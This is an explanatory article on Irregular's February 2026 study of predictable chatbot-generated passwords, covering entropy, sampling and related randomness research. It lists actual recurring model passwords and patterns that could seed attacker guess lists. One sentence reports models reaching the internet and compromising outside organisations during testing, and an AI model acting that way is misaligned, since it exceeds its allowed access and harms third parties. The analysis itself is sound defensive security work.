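# The February 2026 Irregular study of passwords generated by AI chatbots

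## Strong passwords, random choice and the February 2026 study

In *Vibe Password Generation*, Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found that passwords from Claude, GPT and Gemini models look complex but follow narrow patterns, and that Claude often returned the same password in separate conversations. Manthorpe (2026) reported the findings for Sky News on 18 February 2026 in *Are you using an AI-generated password?*, based on research that Irregular had shared exclusively with Sky News. Sky News also asked Claude for passwords, and the first one began with the same six characters as the most common password in Irregular's sample.

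"Vibe-password-generation" is Irregular's own phrase, a play on "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software and not reading the code. In the body of the study, it refers to AI coding tools putting passwords into a program without the developer noticing. The title also applies it to chatbots.

The main tests used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, then the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies have since released newer models, so the results describe only the ones available in early 2026. The security writer Bruce Schneier was not surprised by the results. He wrote in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) that generating passwords is precisely what this kind of model shouldn't be good at, but he still considered it a problem because AI agents that act on their own will be creating accounts.

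### The company behind the study

Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the company as the first "frontier security lab" and reports $80 million in funding, led by the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint. The company mainly runs simulated cyberattacks with the most capable AI models to find out how much they could help an attacker and how well they withstand attacks themselves.

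Irregular does much of that work for the companies whose models it criticises in the password study. Its *A Frontier Fortnight* lists evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude 4 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Anthropic, and of o3, o4-mini and the GPT-5 family with OpenAI. According to Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, Google DeepMind has also hired the firm, and Irregular's founders told the business newspaper Calcalist that they earn revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. The work continued after the password study. In August 2026, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular. The labs attributed this to a misconfiguration.

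Paying clients give a company a reason to soften a finding about their products, and a security company also gains from news of security problems. I wouldn't

 put much weight on either motive here, because Irregular printed the passwords in full along with the prompt that produced them ("Please generate a password"), and anyone with access to the models could run the same test.

### Why the process matters more than the characters

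A password is strong if an attacker who knows how it was generated would still need an impractical number of guesses to find it. Its strength therefore depends on the process that generated it. The password alone shows little about which other passwords that process could have produced or how likely each one was.

People have long chosen passwords that look stronger than they are. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the US standards agency's 2025 guidelines on digital identity, gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password". If a website requires a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, that user is fairly likely to choose "Password1!", which meets the requirement but is still a password that attackers try early.

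The reverse case is "correcthorsebatterystaple", a phrase from the webcomic xkcd that has no capitals, digits or symbols. But drawing four words at random from a list of 2,048 gives about 17.6 trillion equally likely results, and an attacker who knows the list and the method still has to search through them. This particular phrase is now useless as a password because the comic made it famous.

Password managers rely on a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator (CSPRNG), software whose output nobody can feasibly predict. The generator expands a secret value called a seed, which has to come from an unpredictable source, into a long stream of numbers. The password manager then turns the numbers into characters. It should choose each character uniformly, so that every character in the set is equally likely, and independently, so that earlier choices don't affect later ones.

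A small mistake in that last step can make some characters more likely than others. Suppose the generator supplies numbers from 0 to 255 and the program must choose among 70 characters. If the program divides each number by 70 and keeps the remainder, 46 of the characters will each correspond to four numbers and the other 24 to only three, because 256 is not a multiple of 70. The program can avoid this by discarding any number above 209 and drawing again.

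Independent choice also means that characters often repeat, which many people find odd. About five in six random 16-character passwords drawn from a set of 70 characters contain at least one repeated character. Removing the repeats to make a password "more random" makes it slightly easier to guess.

### Measuring unpredictability in bits

The usual measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy. If a process has possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy H, in bits, is:

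H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, so the formula gives exactly 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it gives −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Each toss of this coin is less uncertain because a guess of heads is usually right. The entropies of independent choices add up, so 16 tosses of the fair coin have 16 bits of entropy and 16 tosses of the biased coin have about 7.5.

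When all N outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ N. Irregular used this to calculate the entropy of a properly random password. Its set of 70 characters had 26 uppercase letters, 26 lowercase letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. Each character therefore contributes log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits, and 16 characters contribute about 98 bits, which means about 3.3 × 10²⁹ equally likely passwords. Irregular estimated that the passwords the models wrote had far less entropy, about 27 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 20 bits for one GPT-5.2 password that would have had over 120 if it were random.

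Bits of entropy convert directly into a number of guesses only when every password is equally likely. Shannon entropy is an average, so it can be high even when a few passwords are very likely. For example, a generator that returns one fixed password half the time and a perfectly random 98-bit password the other half has about 50 bits of entropy, but an attacker who knows the fixed password will succeed on the first guess half the time.

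Calculating entropy also requires knowing the probabilities. NIST notes that entropy is easy to calculate for data with a known distribution but hard to estimate for passwords that people choose.

### What a language model does with the request

Claude, GPT and Gemini are large language models (LLMs), which are programs that write text one token at a time. A token may be a word or part of a word, and inside a random-looking password it is often a single character. After the user supplies a prompt, such as "Please generate a password", the model computes probabilities for the tokens that could come next, picks one using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

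When a model generates ordinary writing, some tokens should be more likely than others, because giving every token an equal chance would produce gibberish. Generating a password, however, requires an even spread of probabilities.

An LLM-generated password is one whose characters the model wrote itself. Many AI systems can also run other programs, and a password from a program with a secure random source is tool-generated, even if an AI agent ran that program. Irregular's findings about weakness apply only to LLM-generated passwords.

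### Guessing at a login page and guessing from stolen data

The entropy a password needs depends on how fast an attacker can guess. In an online attack, the attacker submits guesses to a live login. The service can slow or stop this by limiting attempts, so the password has to withstand only a modest number of guesses.

Well-run services store hashes of passwords instead of the passwords themselves. A hash function turns a password into a string of fixed length that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the service hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. In an offline attack, an attacker steals the stored hashes and then hashes candidate passwords on their own hardware until one matches, without going through the login page. According to NIST, attackers can currently compute many billions of hashes per second.

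Services make this harder in two standard ways. They add a salt, which is a random value, to each password before hashing, so two users with the same password have different hashes and an attacker can't prepare a table of hashes in advance. They also use a deliberately slow hash function. In *zxcvbn*, Wheeler (2012) took 10 milliseconds per guess as a safe lower bound for such functions and assumed an attacker with 100 processor cores, who could make 10,000 guesses per second.

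Even at that slow rate, an attacker can try the 10,000 most common passwords in one second. Guessing a random 98-bit password would take about 500 billion years on average, even at ten billion guesses per second. Salts and slow hashes increase the work needed for each guess, but a password near the top of the attacker's list is still weak.

Irregular assumed the conditions most favourable to the attacker, who has stolen a password hash made with a simple, fast function and can make unlimited guesses. Its claims that passwords can be cracked within seconds do not apply to a login page that locks after a few failed attempts. Even a random password does not protect against some attacks, such as phishing, in which the attacker tricks the user into handing it over.

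### What a strength meter can and cannot measure

Many sign-up pages rate a password as the user types it. The simplest meters multiply the password's length by the log₂ of the size of the character set, the same calculation that produced the 98-bit figure. Wheeler pointed out that this method is accurate for random sequences but misleading for most passwords that people choose.

Wheeler designed his own meter, zxcvbn, to do better. It first looks for known patterns, such as dictionary words, names, common passwords, keyboard runs like "qwerty", repeats, sequences and dates, and it recognises common substitutions such as 3 for e. It then estimates how many guesses an attacker who knew to try each pattern would need, and searches for the combination of patterns that lets the whole password be guessed in the fewest attempts. It treats any remaining characters as random. In the example "stockwell4$eR123698745",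 the program would score a surname and a run on the numeric keypad, and treat only the "4$eR" in the middle as random.

An LLM-generated password contains almost nothing that such a program can match, so nearly all of it falls into the leftover category. Irregular tested a password from Claude Opus 4.6, which the estimator in the password manager KeePass rated at about 100 bits and zxcvbn said would take "centuries" to crack. Manthorpe reported that an online checker used by Sky News gave a cracking time of 129 million trillion years for another Claude password. Those ratings would be about right for strings generated by a CSPRNG.

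Better pattern lists would help somewhat, but a meter that rates a password from its characters alone still can't account for what matters most here, which is how many other people have the same password. If a chatbot gave the same 16 characters to a thousand people, the meter would give all of them the same excellent score. It would also give that score to someone whose password manager had happened to generate the same string at random.

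In *Popularity is everything* (2010), Schechter, Herley and Mitzenmacher criticized the password meters of the time. Most would rate 32 random lowercase letters as weak, although such a string has about 150 bits by the formula above, while Yahoo's rated "P@ssword" as strong. They proposed instead that very large services keep an approximate count of how often each password occurs among their users and refuse any that had become too common.

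If no password belongs to more than a fraction r of accounts, an attacker who gets G guesses per account can break into at most a fraction r × G of the accounts. If r is one in a million, one guess per account opens at most 0.0001% of them. The most popular password at RockYou, a site whose passwords had leaked, would have opened 0.9% of accounts, because the site didn't cap how many accounts could share a password. Limits on attempts are a weak defence against this kind of attack, since the attacker tries only one or two passwords on each of millions of accounts.

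Of the 50 passwords Irregular got from Claude Opus 4.6, 18 were the same string. Irregular did not measure that string's share of real accounts, but it must be far smaller, because only some people ask a chatbot for a password and not all of them use the answer unchanged. A popularity count would eventually catch the string if enough users of one service adopted it. It would be much less effective against near-copies, because it counts passwords that differ by even one character separately.

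## What Claude, GPT and Gemini produced when asked for a password

Irregular's main test used a single prompt, "Please generate a password." The researchers sent it 50 times each to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, starting a new conversation each time so that the model had no access to its earlier passwords. They published one password from each conversation, 150 in all. The prompt set no length, did not mention capitals, digits or symbols, and did not indicate what the password was for.

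The researchers accessed Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, which lets a program call the model directly. Bedrock does not add the system prompt (standing instructions) that Anthropic's own apps put before the user's message, so Irregular warns that the apps may behave slightly differently. The researchers accessed GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's own programming interface (API).

GPT-5.2 usually offered three to five passwords in one reply and wrote 135 over the 50 conversations. The published list includes only the first password from each reply, which is sensible because the first influences the ones that follow.

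All three models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a common value for the setting that controls how likely a model is to pick unlikely tokens. A coding agent chose the value when it wrote the test scripts, and the researchers did not notice at first. The value probably matters little for Claude, whose most common password also appeared in shorter runs at 0.0 and 1.0.

### Mistakes in news reports of the test

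The models chose the password lengths themselves. Of the 50 Claude passwords, 33 have 16 characters, 12 have 15 and 5 have 14. GPT-5.2 mostly wrote 20-character passwords and wrote only seven with 16 characters. Several news reports describe a different test. According to Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack*, the researchers asked for 16-character passwords with special characters, numbers and letters. TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* and Reader's Digest's *Warning* also give the 16-character instruction. TechSpot has "6-character", presumably a typing error.

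The researchers asked Claude for one password per conversation, and the repeats came from separate conversations. Gizmodo also reports, incorrectly, that they asked for "50 unique passwords". Repeats would have been much stranger in that case, since the model would have been told not to repeat itself. Repeats across separate conversations are more worrying for users, because two strangers who ask the same question are in separate conversations too.

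The published study compares Claude's passwords with the even spread of characters that a random generator should produce in theory. It includes no comparison with actual passwords from standard random generators, though Reader's Digest says the researchers made one.

### Claude's favourite password and its near-copies

The following counts come from the three published lists.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
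|---|---|---|---|
| Different passwords out of 50 | 30 | 49 | 50 |
| Copies of the most common password | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Length in characters | 14–16 | 16–24 | 14–18 |
| Most common first character | G (26 times) | v (44 times) | k (21 times) |
| Passwords that use any character twice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Claude's most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. Three other strings appeared twice each, and 26 appeared once. TechSpot reported "20 duplicates, 18 of which" were the same string, which is slightly off. Not counting each string's first appearance, there were 20 duplicates, and 17 of them were the most common password.

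Counting exact copies understates how alike the passwords are. All 26 that begin with G share their first eight characters, `G7$kL9#m`. Another password, which appeared twice, is the most common one with a j in place of the G and without the final w. Most of the rest fall into a few groups with similar openings. Seven of the nine that begin with k open with `k7#Tm9$`, and five of the seven that begin with g open with `g7#Lm9$`. The remaining eight begin with x, T, K or j, two for each letter. The second character is a 7 in 46 of the 50 passwords.

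Six characters (L, 9, m, 2, $ and #) appear in all 50 passwords. The whole list uses only 33 different characters, fewer than half of the 70 in Irregular's set. The digits 0, 1, 3 and 6 and 30 of the 52 upper- and lowercase letters never appear.

Claude returned its most common password in 18 of 50 trials, or 36%. With so few trials, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 50%, but even 24% would be far too high for a password generator.

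### Why fifty passwords without a repeated character are suspicious

No Claude password contains the same character twice, which Irregular notes would be very unlikely if the passwords were truly random. Irregular suggests that the model avoids repeats because they look less random.

That is true of the list but not of any single password in it. Suppose a generator draws 16 characters independently from a set of 70. The first can be anything. The second differs from it with probability 69/70, the third differs from both with probability 68/70, and so on down to 55/70 for the sixteenth. The chance that all 16 are different is the product:

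(69/70) × (68/70) × … × (55/70) ≈ 0.156

About 16% of random 16-character passwords have no repeated characters, so one such password is unremarkable. The chance of fifty in a row is 0.156⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰. Some of Claude's passwords are a little shorter, which makes repeats less likely, but allowing for this only raises the chance to about 1 in 10³⁸.

Readers of Schneier's blog argued about this point. One objected that a well-shuffled pack of cards is random and never contains the same card twice. Another replied that a password generator in effect puts each card back before it draws the next. Generators do normally work that way, but avoiding repeats would barely weaken a password. A program that shuffled the 70 characters and dealt out 16 would still have about 95 bits of entropy, against 98 for independent draws. The missing repeats are therefore good evidence that Claude's characters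 did not come from independent random draws, but they account for very little of the weakness. Far more of it comes from the string Claude produced most often and its near-copies.

As with Claude's passwords, none of the 50 GPT-5.2 passwords repeats a character, although most are 20 characters long and only about 5% of random strings of that length have no repeats. In the Gemini list, only `k9#vL2!mP9R&zQ5*` repeats a character, the 9.

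### GPT-5.2 and the letter v

GPT-5.2 produced only one exact repeat. The string `vK7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$` came up in two conversations, and `vG7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$`, which differs by one character, came up in a third. This is far less repetition than Claude's 18 copies, but if a proper generator made 50 random 16-character passwords, the chance of any two matching would be about 1 in 3 × 10²⁶.

The other 47 strings are all different, but they follow a clear pattern. Forty-four of the 50 passwords begin with a lowercase v, five with m and one with a capital V. Twenty-five of those that begin with a lowercase v have Q as the second character. Irregular describes this as "almost half" of the passwords that begin with v, but 25 of 44 is 57%. Twenty-one passwords share the same first six characters, `vQ7!mZ`. The fourth character is an exclamation mark in 49 of the 50, and every password contains !, @, #,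 2 and 7.

A user who saw only one of these passwords would have no reason to suspect it, but an attacker who had read the list could start most guesses with v and make the fourth character an exclamation mark.

### Gemini 3 Flash and the letter K

Gemini 3 Flash never produced the same password twice in 50 conversations, but some were nearly identical. `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4` and `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4$` differ only in the final dollar sign, and `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR5$` and `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR4$` differ in one digit.

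Forty-one of the 50 passwords begin with K, 20 with the capital and 21 with the lowercase letter. Irregular says that "almost half" start with K or k, which is true of each form alone but far too low for both together. The next character is # in 15 of the 20 passwords that start with a capital K, and P in 15 of the 21 that start with a lowercase k. All 15 passwords that begin with kP continue with a 9 and have a v in fifth place.

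Gemini may still produce one password more often than others, even though none repeated exactly. A password that came up 3% of the time would probably appear at most once in 50 conversations. One as common as Claude's most frequent password would almost certainly have repeated.

Claude and GPT-5.2 never used an asterisk, while Gemini put one in 43 of its 50 passwords. Irregular suggests that Claude's passwords may lack asterisks because Claude formats its replies in Markdown, a simple markup language that uses them to mark bold and italic text. Gemini also writes in Markdown, so this can't be the whole explanation. Use of the @ sign also varied, with one appearance in the Claude list and 50 in the GPT list.

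The study doesn't mention it, but the 150 passwords in the three lists contain only one vowel, the u in Gemini's `K#7v!mP92$zQ&u6L`. About one in twelve random 16-character passwords would have no vowels, so most of the 150 would have at least one if they were random.

Exact repetition was thus mainly a problem with Claude, while all three models followed patterns that a reader can pick out by eye.

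### How far the results carry over to other settings

Fifty passwords per model are enough to show that the passwords aren't random, but they are a weak basis for predicting which password a particular user will get. The main test used one wording, and someone who asks for "a 20-character password for my bank" may see different passwords recur. Most people also use a chatbot through its app, which adds a system prompt, and some apps can run a program to generate the password instead.

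Some evidence suggests that the favourites shift. GitGuardian, a company that looks for passwords and keys exposed in code, later collected 200 passwords per model. It reports that its Claude Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter, whereas 30 of the 50 in the February list begin with a capital. The sequence `vQ7!mZ` appeared in only 6% of its GPT-5.2 passwords, compared with 42% in the February study. Both samples were heavily patterned, but an attacker who copied the exact frequencies from one would have done badly at guessing passwords in the other.

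### The second Claude sample, reported by Sky News

News reports give two sets of figures for Claude, both correct, which describe different samples. ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn* gives 30 different passwords out of 50, with one string repeated 18 times. Those figures describe the Opus 4.6 list in the published study. Malwarebytes' *AI-generated passwords are a security risk* (2026) gives 23 different passwords out of 50, with one string appearing 10 times. Those figures describe another batch that Irregular generated with Claude, which Manthorpe described for Sky News.

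The most common password in the Sky News sample was `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR`. Manthorpe gives three others, `K9#mP2$vL5nQ8@xR`, `K9$mP2vL#nX5qR@j` and `K9$mPx2vL#nQ8wFs`. All four begin with K9, then a symbol, then mP. No password in the published Opus 4.6 list begins that way. Only two begin with K, and both are `K9$mTq2&vLpX#8nR`.

Neither the article nor the study identifies the Claude model behind the second sample. It may have been an older model, since the Sky News strings resemble, but don't match, `K7#mP9`, which Irregular elsewhere gives as a common opening for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could also have been Opus 4.6, since one of the ten passwords that model generated at temperature 1.0, `K9$mP2xL#nQ5vR8`, has the same first six characters as one of the Sky News examples. When Sky News tried Claude for itself, the password it got also fit the K9 pattern, but the article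 doesn't name that model either.

It isn't obvious which sample is worse. The Sky News sample has fewer different passwords, so it was more repetitive overall. But its most common password made up 20% of the sample, compared with 36% for the most common one in the published list, so an attacker with only one guess would do better against the published list.

Manthorpe also wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini repeated passwords, although slightly less often than Claude. The published GPT-5.2 list supports this, with one pair of identical passwords. The Gemini 3 Flash list has no exact repeats, so the remark about Gemini must be based on other runs or a looser definition of repetition.

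### Gemini 3 Pro's warning

The researchers also tried the larger Gemini 3 Pro but published no list of its passwords. It supplied a password with a "security warning" against using it. According to TechRadar, the warning applied to sensitive accounts, and the model recommended a passphrase and a dedicated password manager instead.

The model's warning was good advice given for the wrong reason. The stated reason was that the password had been "processed through servers", which Irregular says misrepresents the risk. Sending a password through a chat service does expose it to the company that runs the service, and a copy may stay in the chat history, but this is equally true of a perfectly random password. The warning left out the problem the study had found, which is that other people may get the same password or a very similar one. A user who believed the stated reason might run a language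 model on their own computer, where nothing passes through a server, and trust any password it generated.

The warning concerned where the password had been rather than how the model chose it, so its wording does not support TechRadar's interpretation that AI systems "do not fully trust" the passwords they generate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which generated the 50 published passwords, did not show the warning in the tests.

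### Passwords on sticky notes

In the last of these tests, the researchers used Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, through its web interface with Gemini 3 in "Thinking" mode. They asked for a picture of a sticky note on a monitor with a secure password written on it. The generator strongly favoured the four-word password from the xkcd comic.

Irregular was surprised by this and suggested that the easy password appears because people associate sticky notes on monitors with poor security. Alternatively, an image generator asked to draw a secure password may reproduce the comic because it is one of the best-known pictures of a password on the internet. The test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

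The researchers then changed the prompt to "choose a random password and write it on a post-it note". The pictures now usually showed strings like Gemini's text passwords. The study gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how often either result occurred. Few people are likely to use a password from a generated picture, but the second prompt shows that Gemini's pattern can appear even when the prompt asks for a random password and the output is an image.

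## Why language-model sampling gives predictable passwords

A chatbot uses random numbers to choose the characters in a password, but some characters are much more likely to be chosen than others, so the same few keep coming up.

### How a model writes one character

For each new character, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability pᵢ is:

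pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

Suppose only three tokens were possible: G with a score of 2, k with 1 and g with 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The software that runs the model then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes G if the number is below 0.665, k if it is between 0.665 and 0.91, and g if it is higher. It then adds the new character to the input for the next step.

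Even if the random number came from a cryptographically secure generator, G would still come up two times in three, because the weakness is in the model's probabilities. A password manager makes the same kind of draw but gives each character an equal probability.

Feeding each character back into the model can make passwords more predictable, because an early character may determine the later ones. All 26 Claude passwords that begin with G continue with `7$kL9#m`, so choosing G in effect determined the next seven characters.

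### What temperature changes

Temperature, written T, divides every score before softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

The probabilities on the right are for T = 1. A temperature below 1 increases the differences between the tokens' probabilities, and a temperature above 1 reduces them. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

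At a temperature of 0.7, 52% of Claude's passwords began with G, 18% with k, 14% with g, and 4% each with x, T, K and j. Irregular calculated a first-character entropy of 2.08 bits from these figures. The frequencies at a temperature of 1.0 can be estimated by raising each one to the power 0.7 and rescaling. For G, 0.52^0.7 is about 0.633, and the seven results add up to about 1.607, so G's share falls to 39%. The entropy would rise only to about 2.4 bits, compared with 6.13 for a uniform choice.

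This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats frequencies from 50 passwords as the model's true probabilities and ignores every character that never appeared as the first character. Raising the temperature increases the probability of rare characters the most, proportionally. If each of the other 63 characters had a 0.01% chance at temperature 0.7, their combined share would grow from 0.6% to about 6% at 1.0, and the entropy would be about 3 bits, still less than half that of a uniform choice.

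Irregular also generated ten passwords at each of two other temperatures. At 0.0, Claude Opus 4.6 returned `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` all ten times. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude accepted, it returned the same string twice. Two of the other eight passwords also match entries in the main list exactly, and five of the ten begin with G.

Irregular saw no significant difference between the results at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7. Ten passwords are too few to rule out a difference, since two in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but they are enough to show that the highest setting did not fix the problem. Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for one of its software libraries, gives 1.0 as the default, so a developer who left the setting alone would have used the temperature of this small run, not that of the main test.

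### Why a higher temperature is not a solution

Companies usually cap the temperature of models available only through an API. Vellum, which sells software for building AI applications, lists a range of 0 to 2 for OpenAI and Gemini. At a temperature of 2.0, the same calculation for Claude's first character gives 2.7 bits. The maximum at any temperature is 2.81 bits, the entropy of an even choice among the seven characters observed.

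Some newer models have no temperature setting. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, two months after the password study, and that model no longer accepts one, according to AWS's documentation page *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic's *migration guide* indicates that the restriction also applies to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, so developers can't repeat Irregular's temperature test on those models.

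Removing the cap would create a different problem, because temperature affects every token in the reply. The single characters in Irregular's set make up only 70 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. As the temperature rises, more of the probability goes to the other tokens, and the model becomes likely to write a fragment of a word, perhaps in another language, where a character should be. The password might be hard to guess, but the user could not tell where it began in the surrounding gibberish.

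Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same problem with numbers. They asked models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to sample from simple distributions, first at temperatures up to 2.0 and then at temperatures from 2.5 to 10. The samples failed a standard test of fit every time. At the very high temperatures, the models often failed to put the number in the box that the prompt asked for, and they produced more enormous numbers. The researchers also varied top-p and top-k, which discard unlikely tokens before the draw, but switching them off did not help either.

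### Tests of models as random number generators

Researchers have reported since at least 2023 that language models are poor at simulating dice rolls and coin flips. Much more capable models still have the problem, according to the 2026 studies. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution.

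Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, collected 1,024 separate answers for each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and two Qwen3 models failed to pick evenly from the digits 0 to 9. Across the tests, some numbers, such as 7 and 42, appeared more often than others. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3 gave 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

The models' written reasoning described the right distribution. When the researchers supplied a random number between 0 and 1, the larger models correctly used it to choose from a list. But when the researchers asked them to generate the number themselves, they again produced some numbers more often than others.

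Gu and colleagues also tested how this could affect a security task. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the inspection rates will attack the least-inspected server, which succeeds 75% of the time against a guard that inspects all four equally often. It would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the models almost never inspected one of the servers.

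In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) report the closest of these experiments to password generation. They asked six models for random 16-character strings drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, and collected 1,000 strings from each model. If every character were equally likely, each would appear about 168 times in a model's 1,000 strings.

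| Model | Characters used, out of 95 | Distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 0.082 |
| Grok-4.20 | 82 | 0.197 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 58 | 0.158 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29 | 0.155 |

The distance in the last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which would be close to 0 for an even source. All six models failed the test. Using many different characters does not guarantee evenness, since Grok used 82 and had the worst score. Claude Opus 4.6 used about twice as many different characters here as the 33 in Irregular's list, but the sample was 20 times larger and the prompt asked for a random string instead of a password.

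These scores ignore the order of characters, so they don't measure how often whole strings repeat. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues noticed that Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with `K7mP9xQ2`. Passwords from two older Claude models commonly started with `K7#mP9`, which is the same first five characters with a # sign added. The two companies' models may have learned from similar text, or one may have learned from text that another wrote, but the resemblance alone isn't enough to establish either explanation.

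Asking for many values in one reply spreads them more evenly but introduces other patterns. When Gu and colleagues requested 1,024 digits at once, the sequence sometimes repeated every ten digits, and the first digit was still biased across replies. If passwords behave the same way, asking a chatbot for a list of five and taking the first would not help.

### Where the favourite characters come from

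The bias most likely comes from the training text, because models learn their probabilities by predicting what people wrote, and people have favourite numbers. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that models' "random" numbers changed significantly with the language of the prompt, and attributed the biases to training data that reflects human habits. Gu and colleagues think that 42 is popular because it is common in training text. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from the models' output.

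The order of options in a prompt affects which one a model picks, so word frequency in the training text can't explain everything. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire" and mostly got "up". When they listed the same words with "up" and "down" first, the models favoured "left" and "right", though each word's frequency in the training text was the same both times.

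The passwords also look the way people expect randomness to look. `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` consists of an uppercase letter, a digit, a symbol and a lowercase letter, in that order, four times. None of the 50 Claude passwords has two characters of the same type side by side. Only about one in 200 random 16-character passwords has this property, because a random generator often puts two lowercase letters or two capitals together.

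Irregular guesses that the passwords lack repeated characters because repeats look less random, which would also explain why the character types alternate. Password rules may also contribute. Websites often require every type of character, so the sample passwords in online instructions tend to mix them thoroughly. There is no direct evidence for either guess.

The evidence for Irregular's Markdown explanation is weaker still. Gemini often uses asterisks, and every one of Claude's passwords contains a #, which marks a heading in Markdown. A # only marks a heading at the start of a line, so its presence doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show that a special meaning in Markdown isn't enough to keep a character out of a password.

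The evidence about post-training is much better. Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with versions post-trained in four different ways. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

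The post-trained versions strongly preferred 7 and deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much as the base models, or more. Meta's own post-trained version gave 7 most of the time. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in this test.

West and Potts then asked for ten numbers in one reply and counted the repeats. Random sequences and the base models' sequences most often had three repeats. The post-trained models' sequences most often had none, which happens in about one in 650 random sequences. Claude's passwords also avoid repeats, and in this experiment that tendency came from post-training.

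Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast by reading the models' probabilities directly. They asked for a digit from 0 to 9 with reasoning switched off. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave no digit a probability above 13.5%, but the post-trained version gave one digit 66%. An even choice among ten digits has 3.32 bits of entropy, compared with 3.26 bits for the base model and about 1.1 for the post-trained model. For OLMo 3, an open model from another developer, entropy fell from 3.27 bits to about 1.5 after post-training.

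Raising the temperature does not simply reverse this. West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller post-trained models until their next-token probabilities had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The numbers they produced were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added entropy came from tokens that weren't valid answers.

It is a reasonable guess that post-training contributes to Claude's preference for one password, since the effect appeared in three families of open models. This is unproven, because Anthropic has not released the base versions of its models for outsiders to compare. A base model wouldn't be a safe password generator either, since the Llama base models' outputs were still less evenly spread than a truly random sample.

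### Prompts that make a model's choices more even

Some researchers have tried to make a model's choices more random without an outside source of randomness. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string first and then use it to choose. In one method the models came up with, they added up the characters' code numbers, divided the sum by the number of options and used the remainder to pick one. The prompt works even with models that have no adjustable temperature.

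Using a string's sum to make a choice works because nearly identical strings can lead to different choices. Two of Gemini's passwords, `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR5$` and `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR4$`, differ only in one digit. Their sums differ by one, so they would give different moves in rock, paper, scissors.

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on five kinds of choice, with ten sets of 100 answers for each. For a choice among three equally likely options, the method cut DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target distribution from 0.106 to 0.005, where 0 is a perfect match. An ordinary random number generator scored 0.003. The method improved results for 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task, all except QwQ-32B on a fair coin toss, where the model was already about as good as the generator.

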